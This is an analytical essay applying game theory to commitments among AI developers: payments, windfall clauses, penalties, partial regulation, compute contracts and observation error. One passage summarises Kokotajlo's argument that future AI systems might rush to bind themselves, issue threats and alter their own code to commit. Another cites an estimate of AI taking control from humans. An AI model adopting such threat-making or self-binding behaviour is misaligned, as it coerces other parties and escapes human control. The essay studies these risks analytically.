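Fortune (2026) noted that the essay appeared just after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing, and that some observers suspected an attempt to stir up interest. Tech Trenches called the statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse to slow down. That fairly describes a promise that requires everyone to join. But the promise isn't shown to be insincere just because nobody has yet met its condition, and requiring fewer participants would let more developers free-ride. Anthropic could answer the criticism more fully by naming the developers whose restraint would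 be enough, and by accepting a penalty if they slowed down and it did not.

Anthropic's restraint in November 2026 did not depend on what its rivals did. The company delayed its next training run and, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it ever came to believe safe AI was impossible. These steps counter the complaint that Anthropic would act only if everyone else did. But Anthropic did not threaten to withdraw them if its rivals carried on, so they gave a competitor in a prisoner's dilemma no new reason to slow down.

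## Payments, penalties and rules that reach developers who cannot bind themselves

A developer can also give a rival a reason to slow down by paying it. Suppose A binds itself in the prisoner's dilemma to be Careful and to pay B an amount *t* if B is Careful too. B then gets 3 + *t* by being Careful and 4 by racing, so it will be Careful if *t* is greater than 1. A keeps 3 − *t*. Since A would get 1 from a mutual race, it gains from the offer only if *t* is less than 2. Any payment between 1 and 2 therefore leaves both better off than in a mutual race, without B having to promise anything.

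Matching B's choice would give A the full 3, but only if A sees that choice first and B believes that A would race if B did. A payment requires neither condition, because A can pay after inspectors have confirmed what B did, and the offer works even if everybody knows that A would never race.

Payments have drawbacks of their own. In the assurance game, B would follow A's example without being paid, but if A can't tell how tempted B is, B has a reason to exaggerate the temptation to get money. Regular payments might also attract new developers who hope to be paid for stopping. Paying competitors to hold back could also raise problems under American antitrust law. Makers of branded drugs used to pay generic rivals to stay off the market for a time, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that such deals can be illegal.

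### What a paying developer would choose

If A binds itself only to pay, and not to be Careful, it can profit more by offering B slightly more than 1 to be Careful and then racing. B still accepts, because being Careful lowers B's payoff by exactly 1 whatever A does.

| What A binds itself to do | A's payoff | B's payoff | Who races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Be Careful, and pay B if B is Careful | Just under 2 | Just over 4 | Nobody |
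| Only pay B if B is Careful | Just under 3 | Just over 1 | A |
| Match B's choice | 3 | 3 | Nobody |

A self-interested developer that cannot match its rival's choice will pay the rival to stay out of the race. The public gains from this only if a second developer in the race would have added to the danger.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study this kind of manipulation in general. In their model, players first make binding offers to pay each other depending on what any of them does, and then play the game. A player's "solo payoff" is the most it can get when it alone can make offers. With two players, an outcome can survive only if each player gets at least its solo payoff.

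In the prisoner's dilemma above, the solo payoff is 3, which is also what each developer gets from mutual caution. Mutual caution is therefore possible if both can make binding offers. For instance, each could promise to pay the other slightly more than 1 if it races while the other is Careful. Each would then do better by being Careful, whatever the other does.

A small change in the payoffs can prevent this. Jackson and Wilkie also consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both are cautious and 0 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its cautious rival gets −1. Here too, a player can race and pay its rival slightly more than 1 to be cautious, which leaves the racer with almost 3. Mutual caution yields only 4 in total, so the players cannot both get 3, and at least one will try to pay the other to be cautious while it races. Cooperation fails even though contracts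 are free and enforceable and everybody knows the payoffs.

With three or more players, cooperation is easier to sustain. Suppose A promises a large sum *M* to each of the others if it races. If B were the only other player, it could cancel the promise by offering to pay *M* back. With C in the game, B would have to pay A 2*M* but would receive only *M*, so A's promise stands. The players can then sustain any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. Two players can get the same result by leaving deposits with a third party.

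A deposit is especially useful for a developer whose promises nobody trusts. If B hands over more than 1 in advance and gets it back only if it has been Careful, its rivals need to trust whoever holds the money, not B. An unbound developer could therefore bind itself if it wanted to, as long as both sides accept the same holder and inspectors.

People seem to use payments reasonably well. Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, let participants offer to pay each other to cooperate, under rules that should in theory lead to full cooperation. The results were encouraging, although participants' taste for cooperation and fairness also seemed to influence them. Jackson and Wilkie attribute such favourable predictions in earlier theory to its limits on what players may offer.

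### Paying others to join a careful group

A group of bound developers can share the expense of paying others. Suppose there are five developers, and each unit of caution that any of them takes is worth 1 to each of the five. Taking *q* units costs a developer *q*²/2. A developer that considers only itself takes one unit. If a group of *k* developers maximises its members' joint payoff, each member takes *k* units, because every unit benefits all *k* members.

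| Members of the group | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Total caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 16.5 | 17 |
| 5 | 12.5 | – | 25 |

Two developers gain by forming a group, and a third is indifferent about joining. A fourth would lose by joining, because it gets 10.5 outside the group and 9 inside. The group therefore stops at three, although all five developers would do better if everyone joined.

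Suppose that the three members bind themselves to stay. They gain 7.5 between them if a fourth developer joins, and they need to pay it only 1.5 to do so. To keep both outsiders in, they must pay each of them 4, since either could get 16.5 instead of 12.5 by leaving while the other four carried on. Even after paying both, the three members have about 9.8 each, compared with 6.5 when they were the only members.

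The developers that the founders pay end up with 16.5. A founder could get the same amount by leaving, if the other four carried on without it, so the founders have to be bound.

Economists found this pattern in work on cross-border pollution. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991) showed in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* that only a small number of countries cooperate without transfers, though larger groups can be stable when countries' environments depend little on each other. The 1993 version concluded that transfers financed by the group can enlarge it, possibly to include every country, but only with some form of commitment.

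Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that the result follows almost trivially once the model assumes that some countries will cooperate whatever their incentives, and that this assumption has no place in a theory of agreements that countries must enforce themselves. The objection is serious for states, because no higher court can enforce their agreements, but weaker for companies, because a court or regulator can hold some of them to an agreement. Finus also points out that countries have fallen far behind on payments due under existing environmental treaties, so a promise to pay needs enforcement as much as a promise of restraint. Carraro himself later became less hopeful, arguing in *Beyond Kyoto* that an agreement signed by all countries was quite unlikely even with transfers.

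### Sharing the prize

Developers can also make losing the race less damaging. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams trade safety for speed and the fastest team wins.

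The winner donates a share *τ* of the prize. Let *w* measure how bad companies consider a donation, on a scale where keeping the prize is 0 and a disaster is 1. Enmity *e* measures a rival's victory on the same scale. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 − *τw* and each loser gets 1 − *e* + *τ*(*e* − *w*). The gain from winning rather than losing is therefore

*e* × (1 − *τ*),

instead of *e*. If companies pledge the whole prize, nobody gains by winning and everyone takes full precautions.

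Bova and colleagues' main example has two companies, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. If each company's capability becomes public before the race, their formulas give a 23 per cent chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each company. With a full pledge, the danger disappears and each company gets 1 − *w*, so both gain by signing if *w* is below about 0.42. With five companies, the chance of disaster without a pledge is 45 per cent, and companies gain by signing if *w* is below about 0.67. Companies could therefore gain by signing even if they would rather see a rival win than give the prize away.

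A partial pledge may be less attractive than a full one. If *w* is 0.4 and the two companies pledge half the prize, the chance of disaster falls only to 15 per cent, and each company's payoff is slightly lower than with no clause. If they pledge the whole prize, each company's payoff rises to 0.6.

The formulas in Bova and colleagues' paper suggest that the leader would often want to withdraw after learning it was ahead, although the paper concludes that companies rarely would. In the example with *w* at 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under a full pledge. It would do better without the clause in 72 per cent of races, because a company with a comfortable lead can take precautions and still keep the prize. Even if *w* is only 0.1, the leader would prefer to scrap a full pledge in 60 per cent of races. It might accept a smaller pledge, but the original clause has to be enforceable against the company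 with the most to gain by escaping it. That company may also be the hardest to sue, since Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

The clause in their model takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single unbound developer can block it. A could instead pledge the whole prize to charity alone, without waiting for B. With *w* at 0.4, A's gain from winning would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, but B's would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4. A would become much more careful, but B would hardly change. If A promised half the prize to B instead, B's gain from winning would fall to 0.25. Unlike the payments discussed above, this promise would give B a reason to be careful without anyone having to inspect B's work.

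### Voluntary commitments with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can choose whether to expose themselves to penalties. Pairs of developers race for about 100 rounds. Safe work costs 1 per round, while unsafe work costs nothing and is *s* times as fast. The two share a market worth 4 in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that works unsafely loses everything with probability *p*. The model has 100 developers, who tend to copy whichever strategies do well.

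The prize is so large that the other sums hardly matter. Two safe developers each get half of it. Two unsafe ones also split it and finish *s* times sooner, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Measured per round, mutual safety is better for the developers if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. Safety spreads by imitation only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, this gives three regions:

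| Chance that unsafe work ends in disaster | Better for developers as a group | What spreads without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Before each race, two developers can agree to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. Some developers sign and keep their word, and some of these also punish partners who cheat. Others sign and cheat. Those that refuse to sign may work safely or unsafely, and nobody punishes them. Punishment by the other developer slows both developers down, while punishment by an outside institution slows only the cheat.

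In the low-risk region, developers that refuse to sign and work unsafely come to dominate. In the lower part of the middle region, those that sign, keep their word and punish cheats do best. At higher risks, most developers work safely without signing. Han and colleagues compare this with a system that punishes all unsafe work. If punishment is effective and puts little burden on the punisher, this system also suppresses unsafe work at low risk, where the developers would gain from it. If punishment is less effective, much unsafe work persists in the middle region, and voluntary agreements reduce it. The results are similar whether a peer or an institution punishes, although weak penalties make the agreements less effective and can let cheats survive.

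In the middle region, a developer gains nothing by refusing to sign, because signatories work unsafely against anyone who refuses. Suppose *p* is 60 per cent. Two signatories that keep their word each get 0.5 of the prize. A signatory and a refuser both work unsafely, and each gets 1.5 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.3, adjusted for speed. If the signatory worked safely anyway, the refuser would get 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is more than it would get by signing. The agreement is therefore a conditional commitment that depends on how signatories treat outsiders as well as on the penalty for cheating.

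This makes the model less reassuring for the AI race. When A meets a developer that refuses to sign, both work unsafely, and safe work spreads only because others later copy the more successful signatories. A few frontier companies in a race that happens once may not have time to learn this way. In the model, every developer can also bind itself, and a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues describe unsafe work as desirable at low risk, where the chance of disaster can still be as high as a third, but they count only the developers' payoffs and leave out harm to the public.

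### Rules that cover only some developers

A law can change B's payoffs without B's agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the expected penalty for racing is greater than 1, B's best choice is Careful whatever A does. A common rule changes everyone's payoffs at once. But regulators can't reach every developer, and some laws deliberately exempt small ones.

Take the earlier example in which each of three developers can add 1 to everybody's payoff by taking precautions that cost it 1.5.

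| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule for A and B only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rule for all three | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The partial rule helps all three developers, and C most of all. A and B would each gain another 1 if the rule covered C, while C would lose 0.5. So A and B have good reason to press for wider coverage, even if they don't want to harm C, and C has good reason to resist.

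The example assumes that C carries on as before. In practice, customers, engineers and investors may move to the developer with fewer restrictions, and companies covered by the rule may move work to subsidiaries or countries outside it. Environmental economists call this leakage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that leakage makes staying outside an agreement even more tempting.

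Suppose that covered developers cut their risky work by *D*, that a fraction *ℓ* of it moves elsewhere, and that each unit is *ρ* times as dangerous there. Total danger then falls by

*D* × (1 − *ℓρ*).

If half of the work moves to equally careful developers, the rule achieves half of its intended effect, but if those developers are three times as dangerous, it makes matters worse. *ℓ* could also be negative, because developers outside the rule often learn from the most advanced models and may slow down when those models improve more slowly.

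Companies can support a wider rule for less admirable reasons too. Salop and Scheffman (1983) explain in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a dominant firm can profit from measures that raise its smaller competitors' costs. Unlike selling below cost to drive rivals out, this requires no period of losses and can be profitable even if all the rivals survive. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing but excludes others.

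In their model, such a measure is profitable for the dominant firm if it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's average cost, holding the firm's output fixed. Suppose a safety standard adds 4 to the smaller firms' cost of producing another unit. If customers and smaller firms respond equally strongly to a change in price, the price rises by half that amount, or 2. If the standard adds 1 to the dominant firm's average cost, the firm earns an extra 1 on every unit. Customers pay more, though they may still benefit if the standard makes the product better.

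The same rule can therefore both reduce a danger that A sincerely fears and weaken A's competitors. Others cannot tell from A's support which matters more to A, and A's managers may not know themselves. Others can learn more from the details A asks for. A large fixed cost of compliance falls most heavily on small companies, so a dominant firm that wants to exempt them is giving up an advantage. A limit on how fast each company may improve its models would preserve the leader's lead, while a limit on how capable any model may be would let others catch up. A leader that supports only the speed limit gives its rivals more reason to suspect its motives.

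### Starting with American rules

The most important gap in an American rule would be that it didn't cover China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues for starting with domestic rules anyway. It proposes a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models as the simplest option, followed by one of two longer-lasting limits. One would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. The other would let them use AI for their own AI research only if the model was at least nine months old. Eventually, outside assessors would estimate the danger each company created, and the government would require the company to keep it below a limit.

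The project thinks the US lead over China is about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from imitating American models and using American algorithms. The United States could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. In the meantime, American companies could improve their security, which might increase their eventual lead by making advanced models harder to steal. China might also adopt similar rules because it wants AI to be safe.

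In one illustration, the project supposes that the risk of AI taking control from humans is 75 per cent if companies develop AI at full speed, and that American rules could reduce it to about 40 per cent without letting China overtake the United States. It also suggests that the United States could match Chinese regulation and relax its own limits if China accelerated. This conditional commitment could give China a reason to hold back too.

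The main objection is that any lead the United States uses up now will not be available later. The project concedes that domestic rules alone can gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Its limits on computing power would also gain most of that time while models were still relatively weak, although the project thinks delay is most valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. If China needs American models less than expected, even a year would be an overestimate. The project's members disagree about whether aggressive limits should begin now, but they all support moderate trials. Trials seem the better first step, because regulators would learn how to check compliance while using up little of the lead.

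### Making compliance pay more than a secret breach

A rule changes a developer's conduct only if complying pays more than breaking it secretly. Suppose that a secret breach is worth *g* to a developer and that the penalty is *F*. Inspectors sometimes make mistakes, so let *p* be the chance that a cheat is punished and *q* the chance that an honest developer is. The developer complies if

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *g*.

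If participation is voluntary, an honest developer must also gain by joining. Let *v* be what it gains from joining, after paying for precautions but before any mistaken penalty. It joins only if *q* × *F* is less than *v*.

If *g* is 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma, *p* is 50 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, the penalty must be greater than 2.5 to deter cheating. If staying out would cause a mutual race, *v* is 2, and the developer will still join with any penalty up to 20. But if the others would hold back anyway, *v* might be only 0.2. The developer would then join only if the penalty were less than 2, which is too low to deter cheating. Better inspection that raised *p* to 80 per cent would solve the problem, because a penalty of 1.5 would then be enough. A larger fine would not, because it would make honest developers less willing to join.

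Penalties may still be too small if the prize is large enough. Suppose a secret training run raises a company's chance of winning a market worth $10 trillion by five percentage points. The breach is then worth $500 billion. If the chance of punishment were 50 per cent, deterring the breach would require a fine of more than $1 trillion, even if honest companies were never fined by mistake. Few companies could pay that much, and a company that expected to win might also doubt that anyone could collect the fine.

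Regulators would then have to stop a breach early or make it less valuable. The AI Futures Project proposes doing both. Auditors with extensive access to each company would check how it used its computing power. The company would also have to publish its safety research results and nearly all the code. If it secretly used that computing power to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

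## Binding oneself to speed, and the advantages of staying unbound

A developer can bind itself to race as well as to hold back. In chicken, if B knows that A will play Fast regardless, B gets 1 by being Careful and 0 by racing, so it holds back. A then gets 4, instead of the 3 it would get if both were Careful. The same commitment achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because B races anyway. In the assurance game it hurts both developers, because B responds by racing too, and each gets 1 instead of the 4 it could have had if both were Careful.

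Even in a game of chicken, B may not believe A's threat to race, because A would rather back down than race if B is racing too, and no court is likely to enforce the threat. But A can make the threat credible by spending money early on something that pays off mainly if A races.

### How sunk spending makes a threat credible

The economist Avinash Dixit studied this kind of spending in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979; journal version 1980), where an established firm acts before a possible competitor decides whether to enter its market. If the price for the two firms from the first section is now 15 minus their total output, and each unit of output needs capacity costing 3, the profits are the same as before. When both firms choose at once, each produces 4 and earns 16. When one firm leads, it produces 6 and earns 18, and its follower earns 9.

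In the earlier example, the follower had reason to doubt that the leader would produce 6, because the leader would gain by cutting back to 4.5 later. Now suppose the leader has already built capacity for 6 and cannot get its money back. Producing 6 brings in 36 and producing 4.5 brings in 33.75, so the leader uses all its capacity. If it could return unused capacity for a full refund, it would cut back as before. The follower can therefore trust the leader to produce 6 only because the leader cannot recover what it spent on capacity.

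Building still more capacity would not help the leader. With capacity for 7, it would still want to produce only 6, and the follower would ignore the excess. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to keep competitors out. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit showed that Spence's result relied on a threat the firm would not carry out.

The same reasoning applies to chicken. Suppose the payoffs from racing already subtract the 2 spent on computing power. If A pays the 2 in advance and cannot recover it, A loses the 2 even if it holds back. Against a racing rival, A then gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back, so it will race. B foresees this and holds back, and A gets 4.

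### Contracts for computing power and promises to investors

In September 2026, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing power over a decade, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which drew on a confidential prospectus. About 80 per cent of that spending was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of usage.

| Partner | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
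| Google | At least $111.1 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall in its spending |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | No cancellation unless Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Largely non-cancelable |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancelable at 90 days' notice |

These contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for computing power, but not to race with it. The company could use it to serve more customers or do more safety research instead. But the contracts make racing cheaper, because Anthropic will already have paid for much of the computing power it needs to race. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) found that less than a third of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026 was for serving customers. Most of the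 rest was for training, research and internal use.

The size of the bills also matters, because a bill that A owes either way changes which choice is better for A only if A might be unable to pay it. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, while its second-quarter revenue ran at about $46 billion a year. Anthropic therefore needs much more revenue, which would be difficult to get if its models fell behind.

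Promises to investors look like a weaker commitment to speed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the company's public prospectus of October 2026 to mean that Anthropic must use AI to improve its own AI or lose to its rivals, and that it will not slow frontier development by itself. Investors who bought shares on that basis might object to a long pause. But Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of shares, so investors could do little except sell. Within weeks of the filing, Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks without waiting for its rivals, though a delay that short is only a mild test for a company with contracts that run until 2036.

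An investment works as a commitment to race only if it makes racing more attractive to the company later and rivals learn about it while they can still change their plans. Companies often make large, irreversible investments without meaning to influence anyone. One way to judge whether a company meant to influence its rivals is to ask whether it would have bought as much if they couldn't see the purchase. In the example above, the leader would have built capacity for 4 instead of 6.

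By that test, Anthropic's contracts look like ordinary investment. The company says its customers want more computing power than it has, which is reason enough to buy more. It also redacted its total commitments from the public filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). A company trying to scare off competitors would presumably advertise the figure. But rivals may hold back, or hurry to sign contracts of their own, whatever Anthropic intended.

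If both companies can spend in advance, the one with less to lose from the contest has an advantage. Caruana and Einav, in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which both put resources into developing a very large airliner. Boeing already sold the 747, the closest substitute, so it had more to lose from competition in that part of the market. It backed off, and Airbus launched the A380. An AI developer with a profitable product that a race would soon make obsolete might back off for the same reason.

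### Would an unbound developer want binding power?

The table below shows what B gets in each game if A has already promised to be Careful, if neither developer binds itself, and if only B binds itself.

| | A bound to Careful | Neither bound | Only B bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 | 3, by promising to match A's choice |
| Assurance game | 4 | 4 or 1 | 4, by promising to be Careful |
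| Chicken | 4 | 4, 1 or an average of 2 | 4, by promising to race |

Once A has promised to be Careful whatever happens, B gets its highest payoff in all three games and has no use for the power to bind itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, B may even prefer to be plainly unable to bind itself, because if it could, A might withhold its unconditional promise and insist on a contract, which would give B a payoff of 3 instead of 4.

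If A has not bound itself, however, B can secure 4 in the assurance game with one believable promise, instead of risking a mutual race. In the prisoner's dilemma, B can get 3 instead of 1, provided that it sees A's choice before acting. So if A wants B to accept inspections or legal liability, A should be slow to offer unconditional caution in a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, A has no reason to wait, because its own promise is enough.

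A would not always welcome B's new power to commit itself. Leskelä notes that credible commitments can stabilise agreements but can also make threats more effective. In a game of chicken, B would use this power to commit to racing, which would leave A with a payoff of 1. A would therefore prefer B to accept a narrow commitment device that B cannot use to make threats, such as liability for skipping precautions.

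### Giving up options in advance

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) examines games in which every player can bind itself. The players first choose which options to give up, then play with those that remain. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, this does not lead to mutual caution, because a developer that gives up Fast has promised caution unconditionally, so its rival still races.

Giving up an option can work if only one developer is tempted to race. Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, uses a game with these payoffs, relabelled here for the two developers:

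| | B plays Careful | B plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Careful | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A plays Fast | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A always does better by choosing Fast, while B does best by matching A's choice. Both therefore choose Fast, and each gets a payoff of 1. If A gives up Fast in advance, both choose Careful and each gets 2.

In this game, the developer that cannot resist racing is the one that needs to be able to bind itself. Something similar happens in the RAND example when one developer puts the harm from a catastrophe at 3 and the other puts it at 1. Only the more worried developer would then return its rival's restraint. If the less worried developer gave up racing, its payoff would rise from 5 to 6, because the other would hold back too. But if only the more worried developer can bind itself, its promise will not stop the other from racing.

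Renou also finds that players can achieve efficient cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas repeated a known number of times, where cooperation would normally unravel from the last round backwards. Suppose there are ten rounds, and A gives up every plan except being Careful until B races and racing from then on. B then does best by being Careful for nine rounds and racing in the tenth. B gets 31 and A gets 27, compared with 10 each if both always raced. B cooperates in the ninth round because it would otherwise lose its chance to exploit A in the tenth.

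Ishii shows that players may also do better if they have several chances to give up options. He constructs a game with five options for each player, in which both get 1 if nobody commits. With one round of commitments, and no randomising over what to give up, they can get at most 2 each. With four rounds, one can get 9 and the other 10, because a player can safely give up a tempting option after seeing the other player give one up.

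### Who binds itself first?

Binding oneself first is risky if a rival may be doing the same. Hamilton and Slutsky (1988), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (journal version 1990), let two firms choose when to move. In one version of their model, each firm either fixes its output early, without knowing whether the other is doing so too, or waits and responds. For the two firms above, the profits are:

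| | Firm 2 commits to 6 | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 commits to 6 | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| Firm 1 waits | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

These payoffs rank in the same order as those in chicken, so the contest to commit first is itself a game of chicken. A firm should wait if it thinks the other is more than about 18 per cent likely to commit. Hamilton and Slutsky conclude that one firm will lead and the other will wait, but they cannot say which firm will lead.

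van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, argue that the firm with lower costs will lead because it takes less of a risk. If one firm's cost is higher by 1 per unit, their formulas imply that it gains only about 1.4 by leading and loses 2.5 if both commit. The cheaper firm gains about 2.3 by leading and still earns 3.25 if both commit. This suggests that a developer with cheaper computing power or better algorithms is more likely to bind itself to speed. In laboratory tests of such games, however, clear leaders seldom emerged, partly because participants who waited learned to punish those who exploited them.

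In the other version of Hamilton and Slutsky's model, the firms announce only when they will move, and each sees the other's timing before choosing what to do. *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) extends this version to cases where each side benefits from what the other does, as with caution. If caution is a strategic complement, one developer leads and the other is happy to wait, because the leader is more cautious than it would otherwise have been. If caution is a substitute, a leader would take fewer precautions to make the follower take more, so neither wants to follow and both move at once.

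These results assume a single equilibrium when the developers move at the same time, so they do not cover the assurance game or chicken. In *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, van Damme and Hurkens (1993) analyse a coordination game in which both players prefer the same outcome. Even in this game, the chance to move first does not guarantee that outcome. If a player expects the other to lock in the worse choice immediately, it has no reason not to do the same, although some stricter definitions of equilibrium rule this out.

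### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the advantage of binding first can push players to bind before they have learned enough. He considers future AI systems that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such a system would threaten others if it expected them to give in, and would give in to a credible threat itself. Each system therefore has a reason to bind itself before it learns what the others have committed to.

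The worst outcome occurs when two systems bind themselves without knowing about each other and their commitments are incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines that both resolve to punish bullying but disagree about what demand is fair. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

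Suppose that B can gain 10 as long as A gains no more than 5, and that each further unit for A reduces B's gain by two. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If A has bound itself to accept no less than 6.7 and B to accept no less than 10, they cannot reach an agreement. Similarly, if two developers in a game of chicken each secretly signed enough contracts to make racing its best choice, both would race and get 0.

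Kokotajlo considers the objection that an intelligent system would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. He replies that all the systems would benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing sooner. The economic models suggest that this pressure has limits. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996) point out that uncertainty about how much a rival will commit to makes waiting more attractive. A system whose commitment is likely to conflict with another's also has a selfish reason to wait.

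Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself just by altering its code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. These answers are weaker for companies, which deal with each other repeatedly, can renegotiate most contracts and have to answer to courts. He also hopes, without counting on it, that any system foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to do much harm. He says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

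Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, has suggested accepting unfair demands only some of the time. In the example above, B could accept A's demand for 6.7 with a probability just under three quarters. A's expected payoff would then be slightly less than the 5 that B considers fair, so A would gain nothing by asking for more. The two would still reach an agreement most of the time. B could use this strategy only if it had not already bound itself to refuse.

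### Rigid promises and new evidence

A developer that binds itself early may discover that it promised the wrong thing. Tests might show that a burdensome precaution is useless, or that a danger it had ignored is serious. The economist Robert Pindyck similarly argues that a firm investing under uncertainty incurs a cost by giving up the option to wait for new information.

A penalty of the right size can hold a developer to its promise while still letting it act on new evidence. Suppose A could gain 1 by breaking its promise to get ahead, but might one day find a safer method that the promise forbids and that is worth 5 to it. A penalty of 3 would deter A from breaking the promise to get ahead but still let it adopt the safer method. If getting ahead were worth 10, a penalty large enough to deter A would also block the safer method, so somebody would have to judge A's reasons for breaking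 the promise.

If A judges them itself, rivals have little to rely on, as with Anthropic's revisions of its own policy. Rivals would find an outside body more convincing, although it might be slow or know less than A about the technology.

A promise can allow some exceptions and still influence rivals. In the assurance game, B is Careful as long as it thinks A is more likely than not to be Careful, so A could keep an escape clause that B expects it to use almost half the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A promises to match B's choice, B needs to think there is more than a one-in-three chance that A will keep its word. But B may suspect that A will use the clause more often than A admits.

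A developer that promises only a minimum level of caution needs no escape clause for evidence that calls for more. It can give up its most dangerous options, as players do in Renou's model, and remain free to be more careful. Contracts for computing power, by contrast, make it harder for a developer to become more cautious. Anthropic has to pay Amazon until 2036 whatever it learns about risk, while its management and board can revise most of its promises of caution.

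A promise could require A to give notice before relaxing it. Anthropic's arrangement with xAI is largely binding for only 90 days at a time, but xAI can rely on it during that period. A promise of caution with the same notice period would protect a rival that could restart its own training within three months. The penalty for relaxing the promise could also grow over time. In Caruana and Einav's model, players face a small penalty for changing their announced plans at first, but it grows until changing is no longer worthwhile for anyone. A promise about a particular training run could carry a small penalty while researchers are still testing for danger, and a much larger one by the time rivals have to cancel their own runs.

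## Commitments that rivals see only with error

The examples so far have mostly assumed that a rival learns the truth about a commitment. In practice, developers learn about each other from published policies, press reports, outside evaluators and former employees, and any of these can mislead them. Observation error is the chance that a developer misreads what a rival has done or promised. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight error can eliminate the whole advantage of committing first.

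### How a small error can undo a promise

Bagwell's example has these payoffs, with the choices relabelled for the two developers:

| | B plays Careful | B plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Careful | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| A plays Fast | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

A gains 1 by racing whatever B does, and B gains 1 by matching A's choice. If they choose at the same time, both race and A gets 4. If A can bind itself to Careful and B sees this perfectly, B chooses Careful too and A gets 5. B's payoffs are odd for a dangerous race, since B does best when both race, but the argument depends only on A's gain from racing and B's gain from matching.

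Suppose that B misreads A's choice one time in a hundred. If B is certain that A has bound itself, it will treat any sign of racing as an error and stay Careful. A could then race and get 6 instead of 5, so it would not bind itself. If B is certain that A will race, it will treat any sign of caution as an error and race as well. A would then get 3 by binding itself and 4 by racing, so it races, as B expected. A mutual race is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither developer randomises, however small the chance of error.

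If B observes A's action perfectly, it can't dismiss what it sees as an error. But when observation is even slightly unreliable, a B that has already worked out what A must be doing learns nothing from observing it, and A gains nothing by showing B a commitment.

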